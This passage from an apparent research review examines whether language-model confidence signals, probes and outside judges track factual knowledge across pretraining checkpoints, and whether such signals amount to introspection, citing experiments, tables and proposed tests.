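| One adapter for all checkpoints, with answers from only one | 0.768 | 0.373 | 0.517 |
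| Separate adapters, each with its own checkpoint's answers | 0.778 | 0.351 | 0.471 |
| Separate adapters, each with answers from all checkpoints | 0.757 | 0.360 | 0.506 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both benefits matter, but that seeing several sets of weights matters more. The trivia column supports this conclusion, since one adapter with answers from a single checkpoint nearly matches the full method. On Jeopardy, though, either change improves on separate adapters by about the same amount, so it is uncertain which matters more.

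On Jeopardy, the two intermediate versions do better than plain separate adapters on both the balanced metric and contrast-set AUROC. On trivia, they do better on the balanced metric but have a lower contrast-set AUROC, probably because they can't learn how accuracy differs between checkpoints. One version gives every checkpoint the same labels, and the other gives every adapter the same mixture of answers.

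### A judge trained on other models' mistakes

A separate model can also predict whether an answer is correct without access to the checkpoint that gave it. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The trained model takes a question, a model's name and that model's answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

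On exam questions from MMLU, this general judge predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama's answers. The general judge was also better at predicting Qwen3-8B's correctness (0.867) than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.835). On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight models, the general judge scored 0.876, and a judge trained on that model scored 0.853.

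Xiao and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's knowledge of the subject. When they trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to judge each other's answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is stronger on this exam, with 83.5% of answers right compared with Llama's 78.3%. The advantage disappeared when the judges saw only the question, with Llama predicting its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicting Llama's with 78.2%.

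Seeing the chosen option as well as the question raised the general judge's accuracy by 7 points, but raised the accuracy of judges trained on a single model by only 4. Training on many models therefore taught the general judge, in part, to check answers against its own knowledge. It also learned which questions models tend to get right.

Wang and colleagues ran a trivia-trained version of this judge on their contrast sets, giving it only the question and the answer. The table compares this version with the oracle, and the last column repeats the balanced scores for agreement.

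| Model and dataset | AUROC, outside judge / oracle | Balanced sign, outside judge / oracle | Balanced sign, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.808 / 0.795 | 0.446 / 0.379 | 0.297 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.849 / 0.855 | 0.512 / 0.506 | 0.333 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.704 / 0.840 | 0.282 / 0.349 | 0.263 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.734 / 0.825 | 0.349 / 0.459 | 0.331 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.727 / 0.827 | 0.333 / 0.384 | 0.362 |
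| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.759 / 0.840 | 0.371 / 0.475 | 0.320 |

The outside judge does about as well as the oracle on Olmo 3 7B but worse on Marin and the larger Olmo. The team's explanation is that Qwen3-8B can answer many of the smaller model's contrast-set questions itself, so it can recognise which answer is right. It gets more of the other two models' questions wrong, so it can do this less often. A fixed judge will therefore fall further behind the oracle as the models it judges improve.

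But the AUROC column exaggerates the gap. The outside judge isn't told which checkpoint gave an answer, so it can't favour the later one. On Marin's trivia questions, its AUROC is 0.136 below the oracle's, but on the balanced metric it picks the right answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 67% for the oracle.

It also beats answer agreement on the balanced metric in five of the six rows, without using anything from inside the checkpoints. Wang and colleagues designed contrast sets to require information about what each checkpoint knows, but knowing the subject can be enough for a signal that sees the proposed answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test a signal read from the question alone.

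### A frozen probe during pretraining

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested a signal learned at one checkpoint on later ones, though not on contrast sets. They wanted to estimate a checkpoint's scores on exams, mathematics and coding in about three minutes, instead of the hour or so it takes to generate and grade the answers. Their main probe is a small network that reads the model's activations at many layers while the model processes the question, and predicts the chance of a correct answer.

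A probe trained on Olmo 3 7B after 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and, without retraining, 0.751 at the end of pretraining. A probe trained at 1.4 million steps reached 0.778 on the final checkpoint, less than 0.03 above the early probe. On Apertus 8B, another open model, the earliest probe's AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.743.

Liu and colleagues also tried a LoRA probe, which did much worse, falling from 0.674 to 0.568. They suggest that an addition to the weights becomes outdated as the model's weights change. But Wang and colleagues' LoRA adapters transferred well over a similar stretch of the same model's pretraining. The LoRA probe had a newly trained output layer, while Wang and colleagues used each checkpoint's existing one, a choice they report was crucial. The adapters also saw a proposed answer, which the probe did not, so the two experiments aren't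 directly comparable.

Stable ranking could again come from question difficulty. A different test in the same paper is more informative, because it changes what the model can do while keeping the questions fixed. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint at 800,000 steps and compared the model's average score with the probe's prediction:

| Version of the checkpoint | Actual average | Predicted average | Probe's AUROC |
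|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Mild noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Stronger noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

With the stronger noise, the actual score fell by 0.205 but the predicted score fell by only 0.060, about 29% as much. The probe's AUROC barely changed, so AUROC alone would not have revealed this gap. A predictor that used only the wording of the questions would have given the same prediction as before, so something inside the model did affect the probe's prediction. The cause may not have been missing knowledge, since the noise also distorts the activations that the probe reads, and many of the tasks test reasoning or coding more than recall.

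Frozen probes may degrade faster after pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a probe for information in the prompt while a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Some of the frozen probe's decline therefore came from no longer fitting the model's activations.

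### When do these signals appear?

Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names, but no published study appears to have followed these features from one pretraining checkpoint to the next. The nearest evidence is in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which reports on probes trained on Olmo 3 checkpoints to separate true statements from false ones, with up to a million labelled examples each. For the 7B model, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. For the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the released base model.

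So the information these probes use becomes easier to read as training proceeds, and some of it is present quite early. But each checkpoint had its own probe, and a model that has learned more facts can separate true statements from false ones better for that reason alone. We can't tell from the falling error whether or when a model develops a separate signal for what it doesn't know.

### What else changes between checkpoints

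A model may have learned very little even when its answer changes from wrong to right. Between the 40% and 50% checkpoints, Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on trivia rose by only 1.3 points, but 354 of the 4,960 answers went from wrong to right and 288 went from right to wrong. Some of these changes were probably near-ties. Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives Porto a probability of 0.31 and Lisbon 0.29, and the later one gives Lisbon 0.31 and Porto 0.29. If the correct answer is Lisbon, the question enters the contrast set, but a well-calibrated confidence would hardly change.

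The sign metric counts such a question as heavily as one where the probability of the right answer rose from 0.01 to 0.90, so we shouldn't expect even an excellent signal to score close to 1. A better test of tracking would use questions that one checkpoint answers correctly in nearly every sample and the other almost never answers correctly.

The type of training may change as well. Between its third and fourth checkpoints, Marin trained on 6.3 trillion tokens, but its accuracy on trivia rose by only 1.4 points and its accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 50.5% to 42.5%. Trivia accuracy then rose by 7.7 points over the next 1.3 trillion tokens. The amount of text can't explain that jump, so the mixture of text or some other part of the training had presumably changed. A signal that compares Marin checkpoints therefore partly compares different stages of training.

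Skill at answering can also be mistaken for knowledge. A later checkpoint may follow the worked examples more closely, or give a full name where an earlier one gave an ambiguous surname. The grader would then record a gain even though both checkpoints had stored the same fact. The five fixed examples limit this problem but can't rule it out. Answer agreement could also rise if the later checkpoint spreads its probability over fewer phrasings of the same answer.

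### Planting facts during pretraining

An experimenter could avoid most of these confounds by adding new facts to the training data partway through pretraining and comparing checkpoints a few hundred steps apart. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) developed the basic method in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, though they studied learning and forgetting, not confidence. They took checkpoints of the original OLMo models after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They then resumed training on the usual data, but inserted invented passages into some of it, such as one about a fictional government of Mars.

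The model met each passage either once or ten times, 100 steps apart. After every step, the team measured the log-probability of a phrase from the passage, of the same phrase in a reworded sentence, and of a conclusion that combined several sentences. All three jumped after each encounter and then declined. To measure how much of the gain lasted, they used

retained share = (ℓ_later − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

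where ℓ is the log-probability. If it rises from −10 to −6 and later falls to −8, the model has retained half of the gain. Exact repetition produced larger jumps than paraphrases but faster forgetting, and by the end of the run the two had led to similar improvements.

Later checkpoints gained no more from each exposure to a fact than earlier ones, but the 7B model gained more than the 1B model. Chang and colleagues suggest that training on more text helps mainly because it exposes a model to more facts more often, not because the model gets better at learning them. Forgetting between exposures would also help explain why later checkpoints lose so many answers that earlier ones had.

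The rise and fall is useful for studying confidence because it happens at known times. Researchers could resume training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the passages and once without, so that both versions have almost the same general ability. They could apply a frozen signal at the peak and again after the fact has faded. The passages would still need matched versions that name the same people without giving the facts, since familiarity with a name might rise and fall on the same schedule. Researchers would also need to repeat the passages often enough for the model to state the facts when asked. Chang and colleagues measured changes in probability, and an answer can become many times more probable without ever being the one the model gives.

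## If a signal follows knowledge, is it about the model's own state?

Suppose a signal rises after researchers teach a model that an invented diver was born in Phoenix. The signal must depend on something that training altered, but it doesn't have to be a report on what the model knows.

At least three things inside the model could produce the rise in the signal. The answer "Phoenix" has become more probable, and the signal may be little more than that probability (answer strength). The diver's name may bring up more information of every kind about her, such as her sport and her coach (richness). Or the model may separately represent answer strength or richness, in a form that means something like "I can answer this" (a monitor). Only a monitor would be about the model's own state in a strict sense, because answer strength and richness are just part of recalling the fact.

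If the signal tracks richness, it should also rise on a question that the training text didn't answer, such as her year of birth. But this control can't distinguish a monitor from answer strength, so answer strength is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out.

### How people judge what they know

Psychologists have had the same problem with people. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, he asked whether they would recognise the answer. A later multiple-choice test showed that their predictions were better than chance. Hart proposed that people have a monitor that checks whether something is in memory even when they can't retrieve it.

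Koriat's 1993 theory explains the feeling of knowing without the monitor, by how much information comes to mind. He had people memorise meaningless strings of letters, and their feeling of knowing a string grew with the number of letters that came to mind, whether or not those letters were right. The feeling still predicted memory fairly well, because most of what people recall is correct.

Familiarity with a question can also make people think they know the answer. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and decide very quickly whether they already knew each answer. When familiar numbers appeared with a different operation, people often thought they knew the answer to a problem they had never solved.

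So people and models can both judge accurately, and get better at it as they learn, without directly checking memory.

### What would count as monitoring

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

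Changing a model's knowledge while keeping the question fixed is a good test of privileged access, but it does little to test second-order computation, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. For example, a model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, and we wouldn't call that introspection.

Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything. A similar rule for knowledge would output "yes, I can answer" whenever the leading answer has a probability above 0.6. This rule could follow knowledge through fine-tuning, unlearning and pretraining, and it would be useful, but its output would depend only on the probability of the leading answer.

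Some philosophers would require less for self-knowledge. On one view, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, people learn about their own minds by the same inferences they apply to others. On another, people answer "do I believe it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. The threshold rule comes closer to self-knowledge on views like these.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a different standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. A signal that follows knowledge would fail this standard if an outside judge, such as the one Xiao and colleagues trained, was as reliable and used no more computation.

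### Information that other models lack

If a signal depends on one model's own recall, that model's activations should predict its errors better than another model's activations do. Ashuach and colleagues found this advantage on factual questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly, in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was absent in the early layers and became reliable between about 25% and 40% of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from recall. They found no such advantage on mathematics problems.

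The advantage is small, though. In a comparison that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the gaps on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC. Judging from the percentages published with these gaps, the models' own probes scored about 0.49 to 0.57, so some were no better than chance.

The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, which may account for some of the gap. Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on the full question set, where two models usually succeed or fail together. A probe on model B's activations can therefore learn to predict the same outcome for model A as for model B, which is wrong on every question in the disagreement subset.

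Answer strength also differs between models, so the result doesn't favour a monitor. The team also found that the names and nouns in a question, without its grammar, accounted for much of the probes' success on factual questions, which points towards familiarity. They describe their evidence as correlational.

### Self-predictions after a change in behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested whether changing a model's behaviour also changes its predictions about itself. The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict features of its own output, such as the second character it would produce if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no self-prediction questions among the examples. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched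 the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then reading off the "u". This would explain why its predictions followed the change without further training, since they would go through the same process as its answers. It would also explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

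But Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation gives privileged access without second-order computation. The model extracts a property of its answer, not of a representation of that answer. It might even ignore the word "your" and treat "what would the second letter of your answer be?" as "what is the second letter of the answer?"

Each model also predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on that behaviour did. Llama 70B, for example, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that inherent differences between two models could produce this advantage. The behaviour-change test is less open to that objection because it compares one model's predictions with its own old and new behaviour.

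Simulating an answer doesn't tell a model whether the answer is right. Binder and colleagues note that correctness depends on the truth, which the model can't access directly. They suggest that the model could translate the probability of its answer, which is again answer strength, into words such as "I'm 80% confident".

### Explanations that outgrow their labels

Binder and colleagues first trained the model to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model's behaviour drifts during the self-prediction training itself, so that the training labels become out of date.

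They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a suggested answer, such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained it to predict that change, using the original model's behaviour as the labels. A second term in the loss held its ordinary answers close to the original ones:

L = average of −log p(explanation | question) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

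The KL penalty measures how far the answer probabilities have moved.

Some answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model followed a hint but the trained one ignores it. The label "removing the hint would change the answer" is then no longer true. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour better 79% of the time. The figure was 82% on a task about moral judgements and 63% on one about refusing requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

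To test how accurate the labels must be, the team regenerated them at every training step, making a chosen share match the model's current behaviour and replacing the rest with random alternatives. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched it. At 60% or below, they described neither version well.

That threshold may not apply elsewhere, since it comes from one model and one task. The effect also persisted when all the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, although the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's explanations agreed with the original Qwen's on only 53% of questions. An experiment with different learning rates gave further evidence that agreement doesn't fully explain the effect.

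The test most like teaching facts used nonsense questions. The team trained the model on answers to these questions, but trained it on explanations only for ordinary exam questions. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on. A model trained without the nonsense questions could explain that behaviour only at chance.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Across positions in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. So the explanation seems to reuse the computation that produces the answer. This reuse is a good way to keep the explanation up to date, but it looks more like self-simulation than a separate monitor. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has metacognitive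 awareness.

### The sceptical case and the replies

Some apparent self-reports don't require privileged access. Earlier researchers asked models to predict how strongly they would hold to a stored fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For Llama 3 70B, the classifier's accuracy on the three possible labels was 0.50, compared with 0.46 for the model. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.57 and 0.48. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are.

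Other studies add a vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought". This meets the condition of privileged access by design. But Singh and colleagues added a comparison that changed only the prompt, using text such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts in this case too. When the team offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to its activations. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

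Smaller models can have a simpler problem, a general bias towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept pushed a model towards "yes" as strongly on a factual question whose answer was no as on a question about its own state. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings.

Singh and colleagues conclude that current evidence is insufficient, and leave open whether models introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies on a benchmark meant to exclude outside inference, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. This result addresses at most half the objection, because a model can get privileged access from the strength of its answers, without a monitor.

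The best evidence against a pure answer-strength account concerns stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question along with the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. The model's activations already contained information about confidence at the line break after the answer, before the request for a rating. When the team replaced those activations with ones from a question where the model had been less confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

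These activations also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities did alone. Kumaran and colleagues therefore favour a second-order account, in which a distinct computation evaluates the answer. This is weaker than Singh and colleagues' condition, because a model that checks whether "Canberra" fits a question about Australia's capital could evaluate someone else's answer in the same way. The answer was also already in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can tell beforehand that it will recall something.

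A monitor should also influence what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Stated confidence helped predict when the models abstained, even after accounting for the probability of their chosen answer. In Gemma, artificially raising confidence reduced abstention. But they built the "confidence" direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the margin was small, so moving activations along it should change abstention almost by construction.

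Models trained to judge themselves may rely on several sources of information. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own accuracy used two signals, how concentrated their beliefs were on a single option and what they had learned about their past performance. The paper calls the use of the first signal "first-person metacognition", but under Singh and colleagues' stricter definition it could be plain answer strength. An outside observer with the model's record could learn the second signal, which didn't transfer easily to other sets of exam questions.

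### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start by varying answer strength, the probability a model gives its answer, while keeping accuracy fixed. They would teach a model the home towns of invented people until the right town was always its most likely answer, with a probability of about 0.6 for half the people and 0.95 for the rest. Independently of that probability, they would teach it either two or ten other facts about each person. They could add documents so that every name appears equally often. A signal that rises with the number of other facts reflects how much the model knows about the person, while one that rises only with the town's probability reflects either answer strength or something in the model that monitors it.

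To tell whether the signal is answer strength or something separate, a test would need to change the signal while keeping knowledge fixed. Weakening the signal should make the right town less probable if the signal is answer strength. If it is separate, the model should give the same town with the same probability but become less willing to say that it knows. Kumaran and colleagues' swaps come close to such a test, but the answer was already written and couldn't change. The test needs to use the question alone, along with unrelated yes/no questions to detect a general push towards "yes" or "no".

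| Experiment | Answer strength | Richness | Separate monitor of answer strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer more probable, with accuracy fixed | Signal rises | No change | Signal rises |
| Teach more facts about the same person | No change | Signal rises | No change |
| Weaken the signal directly | The answer becomes less probable | The model recalls less about the person | Only the judgement changes |

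The remaining experiment would look for a component of the network whose removal impairs the judgement but not recall. For instance, the model might still answer 70% of questions correctly while the AUROC of its judgement falls to 0.5. Fu and colleagues traced the yes/no judgement to later layers, which suggests where to look, but they didn't run this experiment. Removing a component that only turns a decision into the word "yes" would have the same effect. To rule that out, the model must still be able to answer ordinary yes/no questions such as "Is Lisbon in Portugal?" The removal should also disrupt other uses of the judgement, such as giving a numerical confidence and choosing to abstain.

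No published study appears to have combined these experiments on versions of a model that differ in a known set of facts. Even a clean separation wouldn't settle whether the signal is about the model's own state, because a small component that outputs "yes" whenever the answer's probability exceeds a threshold could pass the same tests. Singh and colleagues treat separability as a practical sign of a monitor, not as its definition. They also want tests that separate a signal's proposed content from the cue that usually accompanies it.

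For knowledge, that could mean making an answer probable when the model has stored nothing. Researchers could give the model a passage that keeps mentioning Tucson, then ask for the home town of a person it has never encountered. The model may well answer "Tucson" with high probability. A signal that tracks stored knowledge should stay low, while one that tracks the strength of the answer should rise. Fu and colleagues' trained judgement would probably fail this test, since it was highest when the prompt contained incorrect sentences on the right subject.
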